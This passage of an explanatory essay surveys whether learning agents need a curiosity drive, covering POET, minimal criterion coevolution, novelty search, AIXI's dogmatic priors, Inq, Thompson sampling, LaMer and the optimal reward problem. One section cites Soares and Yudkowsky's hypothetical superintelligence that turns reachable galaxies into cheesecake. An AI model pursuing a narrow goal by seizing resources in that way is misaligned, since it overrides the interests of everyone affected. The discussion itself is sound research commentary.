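3. It tested walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor did better than the resident, a copy of the visitor took over.

The walkers earned points for moving forward and lost points for falling, tilting and wasting effort. This is an ordinary extrinsic reward with no curiosity term. The preference for novelty is in the part of the program that chooses the courses.

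Three runs, each taking about ten days on 256 processor cores, produced courses much harder than the standard test for this walker. Training a new walker directly on such a course failed. On three examples, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 required for success. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they were penalized 100 points for falling. Gradually increasing the difficulty from flat ground often worked for the easier courses but not for the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET had used.

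These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because it had already solved the test courses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a problem chosen in advance. The transfer experiment is more convincing, because it compares POET with a version of itself without transfer. That version solved no courses in the hardest category. In each of the three runs with transfer on, POET tested visiting walkers about 19,000 times, and between 49% and 54% of these tests led to a replacement.

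One episode shows why transfer helped, and a designer would probably not have planned it. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied it back to flat ground, where it learned to walk upright and eventually scored 349 points. The original shuffler reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it still did not stand up after 3,000 further rounds on flat ground.

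POET is therefore good evidence that the training reward doesn't need a curiosity term, at least when a program can supply new problems. But it doesn't show that a system can work without any preference for novelty, because POET favors novel courses.

### Minimal criterion coevolution

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, removed that preference as well. Their program evolves mazes alongside networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The program does not measure novelty or rank candidates by performance, and it has no final objective. Even so, a single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful paths through them, and the mazes became more complex.

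The rule works because it discards failures without preferring one success to another, so random changes can accumulate. This also makes progress slow. A network that solves its maze clumsily is under no pressure to improve. If a new maze is slightly too hard for every current network, the program deletes it, even if one of them could have solved it after some training. POET keeps such problems and trains on them.

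The strictness of the criterion also matters. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that evolution stagnated both when the criterion was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies minimal criteria to language models, using one filter to remove models that produce gibberish and another to remove tasks that no current model can solve.

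Minimal criterion coevolution shows that open-ended learning can work with selection criteria that are very easy to meet. The system doesn't have to measure novelty or learning progress. It may be enough to keep the problems solvable and the solvers competent while both continue to vary.

### Natural evolution

Natural evolution also imposes a minimal criterion, since organisms must survive long enough to reproduce. It generates problems as well as solutions. For example, the evolution of trees created the problem of reaching their leaves, which giraffes and caterpillars solve in different ways. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes natural evolution as effectively open-ended on geological timescales, but acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-ended evolution.

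Biological evolution is the strongest case of open-ended production without curiosity. It has lasted far longer than any experiment, and curiosity can explain very little of it. Life evolved for roughly three billion years before there were any animals, and plants and fungi have kept diversifying without any sign of curiosity.

Lehman and Stanley go further and suggest that evolution is itself a kind of novelty search. They draw on a view they describe as controversial in biology, that complexity is mainly a by-product of random change. Cells have a minimum complexity, so lineages that drift at random will sometimes become more complex, and strong selection can hinder this by eliminating intermediate forms. They also point out that animals sometimes prefer novelty in a mate. Female guppies, for example, choose unfamiliar males. But organisms that don't choose their mates evolve too.

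A defender of curiosity can reply that evolution is too slow to be a useful model for a machine. Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the hard maze, which would take a real robot more than three weeks at one attempt per minute. Evolution also relies on discarding most of its candidates, which a single robot learning within its own lifetime cannot do.

One could also reply that evolution is not a learner. A child who learns to stack blocks gains a new skill, but a lineage of bacteria can become resistant to a drug without any single bacterium learning to resist it. The definition by Sigaud and colleagues covers new kinds of organism as well as new skills, so evolution can be open-ended without being open-ended learning. This objection is weaker against POET, whose walkers improve through training and take what they have learned to new courses.

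Evolution produced new forms for a very long time before curious animals appeared, so not every open-ended process needs curiosity. This leaves open whether an individual learner needs it. The fact that evolution eventually produced curious animals suggests that a drive is useful to a creature that must learn a great deal in one lifetime.

### Why the novelty runs out

Novelty search depends on people to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley found that it still worked well when they recorded the robot's position 200 times during an attempt, or noted only roughly where it stopped. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. With that description, a robot on the right route could look the same as one in a dead end at the same distance from the exit.

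Novelty search also struggles when there are too many ways to be novel. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could score well for novelty by wandering in slightly different directions outside it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal in 2. With the walls in place, a robot usually had to learn to get around the maze to do something new.

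*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on a list of course features such as stump height. The program tries all its walkers, past and present, on a new course and ranks them. A course counts as new if it changes the ranking. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves part of the judgement to a model, which proposes what a simulation should evolve towards next.

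Enhanced POET also generates its terrain with small neural networks, which can in theory produce any landscape. To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walkers so far and that the system went on to solve. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, because the program had run out of new combinations of gaps, stumps and roughness. In the enhanced version, it was still rising at 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. They still expect the count to level off eventually, because this walker can physically cross only so many kinds of obstacle course.

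Making the walkers curious would not remove this limit, any more than curiosity helps an agent in a small room.

Recent work suggests that plateaus are still common, though the evidence is thin. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) ran evolution without any score for success. Organisms had to stay within limits on energy and other resources, and an archive reintroduced old variants when the population became too uniform. In 7 of 12 runs, genetic changes continued to take hold, but in all seven the organisms' complexity levelled off within the same narrow range. Without the archive, more than 90% of runs failed, so the system still needed something to preserve variety. Sharma then let organisms leave lasting chemicals in their surroundings, hoping they would create new problems for each other. Over 50,000 generations, they became no more complex than a control group whose chemicals had no effect. Sharma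 suggests that the simulated world's fixed physics may cause the plateau. The study was short and covered only one system.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes an initial burst of adaptation followed by stagnation as typical of artificial evolution, but as background to a proposal, not as a new result. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a system for evolving programs that spends two generations choosing its actions purely by an exploration bonus when the best score stops improving, and goes back to normal once the score rises. These are plateaus in performance, which can occur while a search is still producing new things, but the remedy is notable because the search becomes more exploratory only when it is stuck.

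There is at least one recent exception. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulates how technologies develop, and in some runs complexity kept growing until it reached the limit the researchers had set. This shows that growth need not level off under the right conditions. But the model represents technologies only abstractly, so it doesn't show that a learner could keep finding new skills in the same way.

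## Exploring because the task makes it worthwhile

A creature that has to learn within one lifetime might explore only because doing so serves its other goals, like the oil company that drills test wells. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a machine could do all its exploring for this reason. He compares curiosity with the survival instinct: a robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to avoid trucks, because it can work out that it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked. Similarly, a machine with difficult goals will probably have to notice what surprises it and investigate until it has an explanation, but it can do this without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

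Soares thinks people confuse curious behaviour with the drive that produces it in humans, and with the value humans place on it. A capable AI will probably need the behaviour, but it doesn't follow that it will have the drive or share the value. This argument does not rule out curious machines. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, though this is less likely for a superintelligence than calculating what information is worth.

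One difficulty is that the value of information is often hard to foresee. The supplement gives the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt with treasure buried under it. A curious person might dig there for no particular reason, while a machine that calculated the expected benefits might not. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that people find some oddities more interesting than others because evolution has tuned their instincts to what was worth investigating. A machine could learn from past discoveries what is worth investigating and set aside some time to check anomalies. This is plausible for a machine that knows a lot about past discoveries, but less so for one that has only begun to learn.

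### Two levers

Suppose an agent makes N pulls in total, choosing between two levers each time. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to its always giving 1. A single pull of B reveals which reward it gives.

On the first pull, B looks worse, because its expected payment is only 0.3. But if B pays 1, the agent can go on pulling it and collect N in total. If B pays 0, the agent has wasted one pull and can collect 0.5 on each of the remaining N − 1. Trying B first is therefore worth

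0.3 · N + 0.7 · 0.5 · (N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35,

compared with 0.5N for always pulling A.

| Pulls | Always A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 64.65 |

Even with no reward for learning, the agent should explore if it has at least three pulls left. If someone told it in advance what reward B gives, it could expect a total of 0.65N over N pulls, which is 0.15N more than it could expect without that information. Finding out by trying B lowers the 0.65N total by 0.35, so exploring is worthwhile when 0.15N is greater than 0.35.

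A curiosity reward would change when the agent explores. The first pull of B yields an expected 0.88 bits of information, however many pulls remain. If the designer added this to the payment with a weight of 1, the agent would try B even on its last pull, when it could no longer use what it learned. It would also try B if B could pay at most 0.4, even though B could then never be the better lever.

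An agent that explores for the sake of a task also stops when exploring no longer helps. The lever agent has nothing left to investigate after pulling B once. The supplement describes a superintelligence that wants only to consume tasty cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies it can reach into cheesecake made with the best recipe and never experiment again. Such an agent would keep learning only if exploring kept helping with its task.

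### Planning over future beliefs

The lever calculation is a small case of what researchers call the Bayes-adaptive problem. The agent treats its own beliefs as part of the situation and plans how they will change. Let b stand for its current beliefs and n for the number of steps left. The most reward it can expect is

V(b, n) = max over a of Σ P(o | b, a) · [r + V(b′, n − 1)],

where the sum runs over every observation o that might follow action a, r is the reward that comes with it, and b′ is what the agent will believe after seeing it. With no steps left, V is 0.

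With three pulls left, choosing A gives 0.5 now but teaches the agent nothing, and the remaining two pulls are worth 1, for a total of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Choosing B gives 0.3 · (1 + 2) + 0.7 · (0 + 1) = 1.6. Information adds value in this formula only because better beliefs lead to better choices later.

An agent that could solve this equation would explore exactly as much as its beliefs and its task made worthwhile. One commenter on Soares's post points out that the agent's behaviour might look like curiosity to a naive observer, although it places no intrinsic value on information and would not explore unless it expected exploring to help with its task.

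In a large world, nobody can solve the equation exactly. If an agent has ten actions and ten possible observations, each step can turn out in 100 ways, and the next ten steps in 10²⁰ ways. For each of these, the agent would have to recalculate the probability of every hypothesis about the world. Practical programs therefore look only a few steps ahead and sample some of the possibilities, so they can miss information that would be useful much later.

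### When exploring never looks worthwhile

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can stop exploring too early. Suppose the lever agent can keep pulling levers forever but discounts the future, so that each payment counts for 99% as much as the same payment one pull earlier. Trying B is then worthwhile only if the probability that B pays 1 is above about 1%. An agent that puts that probability at 0.5% will always pull A. If B does pay 1, the agent will never find out, because pulling A gives it no information about B.

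Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent he introduced in 2000, was a candidate for avoiding such failures. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, typically a higher one to environments that a shorter program can describe, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it. Researchers had hoped it would be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall would eventually vanish in any computable environment. The shortfall is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the agent's own, starting from the agent's current position.

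Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI does not achieve this, as Leike and Hutter recount in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They went further and constructed what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, however poor, they give a very high prior probability to a "hell" that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs from it. Every other computable environment keeps some probability too.

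The agent never gathers evidence against hell, because as long as it obeys the policy, it would observe the same things in the normal world and the hellish one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives hell a probability of about 99%. Departing from the policy can then be worth at most about 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward in every other world. The agent therefore obeys if it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

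With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any lever that gives some reward. In a game where it earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, it can keep following a rule that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extended the result to agents that consider a narrower range of possible worlds.

AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. This problem disappears in some restricted settings. For example, an agent that follows its beliefs eventually acts optimally if it can reach every situation from every other and it becomes more and more farsighted.

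Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior unnatural, and nobody would choose it deliberately. Their result shows that a bad prior can harm an agent even if the agent considers every computable environment. It does not show that a sensible prior would usually do much harm. An agent can also be right not to explore, even if it never becomes optimal as a result. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of levers, one of which is known to pay slightly less than 1. Exactly one of the others pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If there are 100 unknown levers and the known one pays 0.999, an agent that never explores loses only 0.1 over 100 pulls, while an agent that searches for the best lever would lose about 50.

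### Exploring more than beliefs recommend

One remedy is to make the agent explore even when it expects exploring to reduce its reward. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter developed, does this in bursts. The agent normally picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But whenever it could expect to gain more information than a certain threshold, it follows the policy with the highest expected information gain for a period. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties.

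The bursts become rarer because the agent begins with limited uncertainty about which environment it is in. Between bursts, it has roughly accurate beliefs about the results of every course of action, including those it would not otherwise have tried. Therefore, as long as its planning horizon doesn't grow too quickly, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall over its lifetime approaches zero.

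Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved a stronger guarantee with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of them the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. It includes expeditions that it could already have begun. It takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

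ρ = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G},

where G is the expedition's expected information gain and η is a constant that sets how readily the agent explores. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the second makes Inq less likely to explore as there is less to learn.

Inq's shortfall approaches zero with probability 1 in any computable environment, as long as the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted. This result requires random choice, because Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can achieve it. An agent that explores at random can explore infinitely often even though the probability of exploring at any given step falls towards zero.

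The guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes. To complete a ten-step expedition, Inq must choose to continue it ten separate times, and the formula gives this a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. Inq is also impossible to compute in full, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in small grids with a single dispenser that usually gave a reward of 1. It did about as well as BayesExp on both grid sizes, but exploring well in such a world only requires visiting new cells.

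BayesExp and Inq have something like curiosity, since information gain determines what they do when they explore. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, doesn't use information gain. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. The agent that planned perfectly never tried lever B. A Thompson sampling agent with the same beliefs gives B a 0.5% chance of paying 1, so it will draw that hypothesis about once in 200 draws, pull B and find out what it pays.

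The method works because the probability of the true hypothesis never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a false hypothesis predicts a better result, the agent discovers the error by acting on that hypothesis. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall approaches zero in every environment the agent considers possible, which can include all computable ones. But Thompson sampling's guarantee is weaker than Inq's. In their counterexample, a detour may have become worthwhile at any time, so the agent has to keep checking it. The checks become rarer but never stop, and the agent loses the same amount of reward on each one.

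The random draws can also waste time. Cohen and colleagues found that Thompson sampling did worse than Inq and BayesExp on the larger of their grids. They suggest that the agent often drew a world where the dispenser was too far away for its short-range planning, and then wandered at random instead of looking in new places.

Thompson sampling can spread exploration across agents that never explore individually. The same commenter on Soares's post imagines a population of robots that pool what they learn in a shared model. Each robot commits to one hypothesis until it succeeds or fails, more like a fanatic than a curious person.

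### What the theorems make necessary

These results prove a version of the claim that a learner must explore. To eventually act optimally in every computable environment, an agent must sometimes explore even when it doesn't expect exploring to increase its reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to AIXI.

Thompson sampling explores without a curiosity term in its reward, so the results do not prove that the reward must include one. Inq's stronger guarantee may not require one either. Leike and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that Thompson sampling could achieve it by drawing a new hypothesis at every step, under strong assumptions about discounting. The theorems also don't require the agent to value knowledge as a final goal.

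But not every simple form of random behaviour is enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something that becomes visible only at intervals that grow exponentially. They write that methods based on information gain, a form of curiosity, are among the few known to work in general environments, which is a very demanding problem.

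It is not clear that a learner should try to be asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can satisfy the definition by falling into a trap, because its shortfall is zero if every policy is equally bad from then on. Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that, under an assumption about the environment, asymptotically optimal agents end up either destroyed or incapable of being destroyed. Eventually acting optimally is also different from learning forever, since Inq explores less and less, like the curious agent in a small room.

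### Learning to explore from task reward

A machine can behave as if it had calculated the value of information without doing the calculation. In meta-reinforcement learning, training on many related tasks teaches an agent how to learn a new one. Suppose a program trains a neural network that has a memory on thousands of pairs of levers, and B pays 1 in 30% of the pairs. If the network gets only one pull per pair, it will learn to choose A. If it gets three pulls and is trained to increase their total payment, it can learn to try B first and keep pulling it only if it pays. The trained network explores even though its only reward is the levers' payments.

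Duan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and others developed this approach in 2016, using networks that carried information from one attempt to the next. AdA, a DeepMind agent that Hughes and colleagues say was open-ended for about a month, belongs to the same line of work. It is especially relevant here because it combines learned exploration with a very large supply of tasks.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents built on a language model. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting position. After a failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. LaMer then adds the reflection and a record of the attempt to the agent's input. The model's weights don't change during testing, so the agent adapts to a new task only through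 this text.

The training reward credits earlier attempts with later success. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the task rewards from the three attempts. The first attempt then receives

G₁ = g₁ + γ · g₂ + γ² · g₃,

where γ is usually 0.6. If the agent fails once and then succeeds, its first attempt still earns 0.6 of the reward for success, so training can reinforce a failed attempt that revealed something useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give that attempt nothing.

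Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on Minesweeper and on a simulated online shop. They compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same number of attempts for each training update.

| Tasks solved (%) | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
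| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and the shop, where the agent can't see everything at the start, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. We would expect this if the agent had learned to give up some immediate reward for information, as the lever agent does. In Sokoban the agent can see everything from the start, so the improvement there probably comes from learning from mistakes rather than discovering hidden facts.

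LaMer's behaviour was also more varied than the conventionally trained agent's. But variety is not enough, because the original model's behaviour was the most varied and it solved few of the tasks. The reflections seem to matter more. When Jiang and colleagues gave the agent only the records of its earlier attempts, its success on Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%. When they gave it only the reflections, its success rose slightly, from 55.9% to 56.4%.

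The agents could apply what they learned to somewhat different tasks. In a text-based simulation of household chores, both kinds of agent trained on tasks such as cleaning and heating objects. On an unfamiliar task, cooling an object and putting it away, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time and the conventionally trained agent 58.1%. But these chores are closely related, and the main results come from one small model, so this doesn't show that the agents would explore well in an entirely new setting. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because each attempt depends on the one before.

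The experiments are good evidence that useful exploration can develop without a curiosity reward, but the designers made exploration worthwhile by choosing the tasks, allowing repeated attempts and crediting early attempts with later success. The original model could also already solve some of the tasks, with single-attempt success rates between 1.4% and 6.8%, so training had some successes to reinforce. An agent choosing at random in the passage with 60 forks would have had none. Another commenter on Soares's post objects, much as Schmidhuber does, that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but a less capable learner may need a drive to get that far.

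## Why evolution or a designer would build in a drive

A drive could be a shortcut for a learner that cannot work out when exploring is worthwhile. Evolution could favor such shortcuts, since an animal that starves while it is still learning leaves no offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a small-scale computer search. They chose a measure of fitness, such as how much a simulated animal eats during its life, and looked for the reward that would lead the animal to the highest fitness. The best reward could be fitness itself or something different.

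### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the problem. The optimal reward function for an agent is

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)].

- R is the set of reward functions under consideration.
- h is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything the agent observes and does while it learns from the reward r.
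- F(h) is the fitness the agent achieves in that lifetime.
- E is the average over chance events and over the range of environments in which the agent might find itself.

Solving the problem takes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent starts life knowing nothing, receives the reward r and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, a program repeats this for many lifetimes and reward functions, and keeps the function whose agents were fittest on average. Each agent learns facts about its own environment, such as which corner contains food. The reward function can only capture what holds across environments, for example that food is always in boxes.

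If R includes a reward equal to fitness, the optimal reward cannot do worse than that reward. The experiments tested whether it does better.

### What the simulated animals needed

In the first experiment, an animal lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one whenever it ate. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that did better than the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because an animal that disliked thirst too much spent its time drinking and seldom ate.

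The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, however, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box less unpleasant than anything else a hungry animal could do. Animals with this reward "played" with the empty boxes and already knew how to get food when it appeared, whereas animals with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

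Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Having sex predicts reproductive success more directly than childhood play does, but evolution may have made both rewarding for the same reason. But the experiment with boxes is weaker evidence about curiosity. The animals were rewarded for opening boxes, and the reward would have stayed the same after they knew everything about boxes. Since the reward functions could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes, the search could not have found a reward for learning.

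A third experiment came closer. A bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could not see a worm until it was in the same place. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. This time the reward could include a term

1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The term is 0 for an action the bird has just repeated and approaches 1 for one it hasn't tried for a long time.

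With a reward only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61, and one with the best reward ate about 409. The best reward gave the recency bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating. The recency bonus never fades, so the bird will keep patrolling the corridors long after it has learned all it can about them. Endless exploration was useful here because the worms kept moving, but it did not produce open-ended learning.

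### Limits that a reward can make up for

The bird did badly with a reward for eating because its world model was flawed. The model predicted what would happen next from the bird's current observation alone, so the bird kept expecting food where it had found food before. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared this bird with one that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal and planned accordingly. In longer runs, the bird with the recency bonus ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps and the bird with the better memory ate about 115, so the bonus made up for much of the flaw but not all of it.

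They also tested a bird that could see the worm fully but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. At a planning depth of zero, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At a depth of eight or more, it could always foresee a meal, and rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. At depths in between, the recency bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead.

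From results like these, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. This is true almost by definition for an agent that already follows the policy with the highest expected fitness, because no change of reward could lead to a better policy. Singh and colleagues recount that the economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people. A creature that fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about how many descendants it has, but one without that understanding does better if it also cares about eating and sex.

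An agent is "without limits" only if its beliefs are also sound. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior it can still follow a poor policy forever, so a reward for exploring might help it.

Some limits call for a drive other than curiosity. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the direct route to food led through a dark room with two squares that the agent could not tell apart. An agent rewarded for eating kept going in and out on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a large penalty for going where the world model was persistently wrong and a small, fading bonus for unfamiliar actions. With this reward, the agent took the route around the room and ate about 90 times per 1,000 steps instead of 14. The penalty is nearly the opposite of the reward for prediction errors that Schmidhuber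 gave his first curious agent. Studying the room would have wasted time because the agent's model could not represent it correctly.

A short life can also limit an agent. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish, worth 1 point each. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly penalised eating fish, even though the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm, because the agent would not have lived long enough for learning to fish to be worthwhile. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured eating fish and penalised eating worms.

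This result complicates Caron and colleagues' warning that an intrinsic reward can change the problem an agent is solving. Designers can avoid this with potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But Singh and colleagues point out that this guarantee is of little use when the agent cannot reach the best policy. In that case, a reward that permanently changes the agent's behaviour may be better for the designer.

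### Calculated or built in

In the two-lever example, a curiosity bonus can replace planning. An agent that looks only one pull ahead never tries lever B, because B's expected payoff is 0.3 and lever A pays 0.5. A bonus of slightly more than 0.2 for trying B would lead the agent to try it. An agent that looks two pulls ahead needs a bonus of only slightly more than 0.05, and one that looks three pulls ahead needs none.

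Sorg proves that a bonus of this type can work much more generally. His agent tracks its uncertainty as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, but cannot plan how its beliefs will change. It explores efficiently if it gets a bonus proportional to the variance of its beliefs. For lever B, that variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a bonus equal to the variance is just large enough to make the agent try B, and it disappears once the agent has done so. On the last pull, though, the bonus would reduce the agent's reward by 0.2 on average.

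People disagree over whether an agent can calculate the value of exploring or needs a built-in drive, therefore, largely because they have different agents in mind. Soares's argument applies best to a machine that has good beliefs and plans far ahead, while Schmidhuber and Cannell are thinking of learners that cannot yet do so. They can still disagree about how early in its development a machine can do without the drive, which depends on the machine and its environment.

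The optimal reward problem varies only the agent's reward, but the outer loop could improve the agent's starting policy instead. Jiang and colleagues' LaMer did this with only task rewards. So although a limited agent may need help from outside its own lifetime, that help doesn't have to be a drive.

### Learning the reward by machine

Trying every reward function is feasible only for tiny problems. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that adjusts the reward gradually during an agent's life. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and represented the reward function as a neural network with a memory of the agent's whole life. Training works like this:

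1. The program draws a new task and creates an agent with a random policy.
2. The agent acts, and the network gives it a reward at each step, based on everything that has happened in its life so far.
3. The agent updates its policy using only these learned rewards.
4. The program estimates how a small change in the network would have changed the agent's policy, and through it the task reward for the rest of its life. It then adjusts the network in the direction that would have increased that reward.

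The reward function has to be useful to beginners, because each new agent inherits it but none of the earlier agents' skills. In one test, agents had to find a goal hidden in a set of empty rooms. The goal stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of an agent's lifetime and moved for the next agent. A good reward function should therefore get the agent to explore new places until it finds the goal, then go straight back to it in later episodes.

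Zheng and colleagues report that rewards for seeking information emerged when information was useful for the tasks. They also found that a learned reward function could help agents with different learning algorithms, or in environments where actions had different effects, whereas a policy transferred badly. They explain that a reward specifies what an agent should aim for, while a policy specifies how it should act. Their experiments used small grid worlds and trained the rewards on the same kinds of task that later agents would face. The information-seeking was also temporary by design, since an agent that kept searching after finding the goal would have scored worse.

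Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, had the outer loop search for short programs instead of training a network. Each program computed a reward from components such as neural networks and memory buffers. The search found two new curiosity algorithms that did as well as published ones or better, both in grid navigation and with a simulated walking ant. This suggests that a single curiosity formula can be useful in quite different environments. The result is less surprising, though, because the researchers were looking for curiosity algorithms and supplied components suited to building them.

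### "Reward is enough"

Satinder Singh, who helped to formulate the optimal reward problem, also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (2021) with David Silver, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. *Reward is enough* proposes that intelligence and the abilities associated with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them if it is to do well in a forest. A designer would not need a separate objective for perception, memory or social skill, because a rich enough world would make them all useful for getting food. By the same reasoning, exploration would not need its own reward.

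This is compatible with the experiments on optimal rewards, because Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience a learner would need. A hungry squirrel with unlimited lives might learn everything it needed from hunger alone, but a drive such as curiosity could let it learn the same things within one life. The hypothesis also depends on the world being rich, since a squirrel in a cage with a full bowl would learn very little from hunger.

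Critics have objected to relying on a single reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) argues that one number cannot adequately represent several conflicting objectives. In an example from Steven Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a young bird is learning to sing. If a single reward for good singing controlled everything the bird did, it might keep singing when it should be looking for food. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that controls the song could have its own training signal, while another reward determines when to sing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) considers where the reward comes from. It is supplied by an engineer in AI research and by evolution in animals. A full account of an agent's goals would therefore also have to explain the process that produced them.

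Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable outcomes in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They also sketch a two-level system in which user feedback shapes which measurements the agent tries to improve. This resembles the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness.

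### What designers are likely to do

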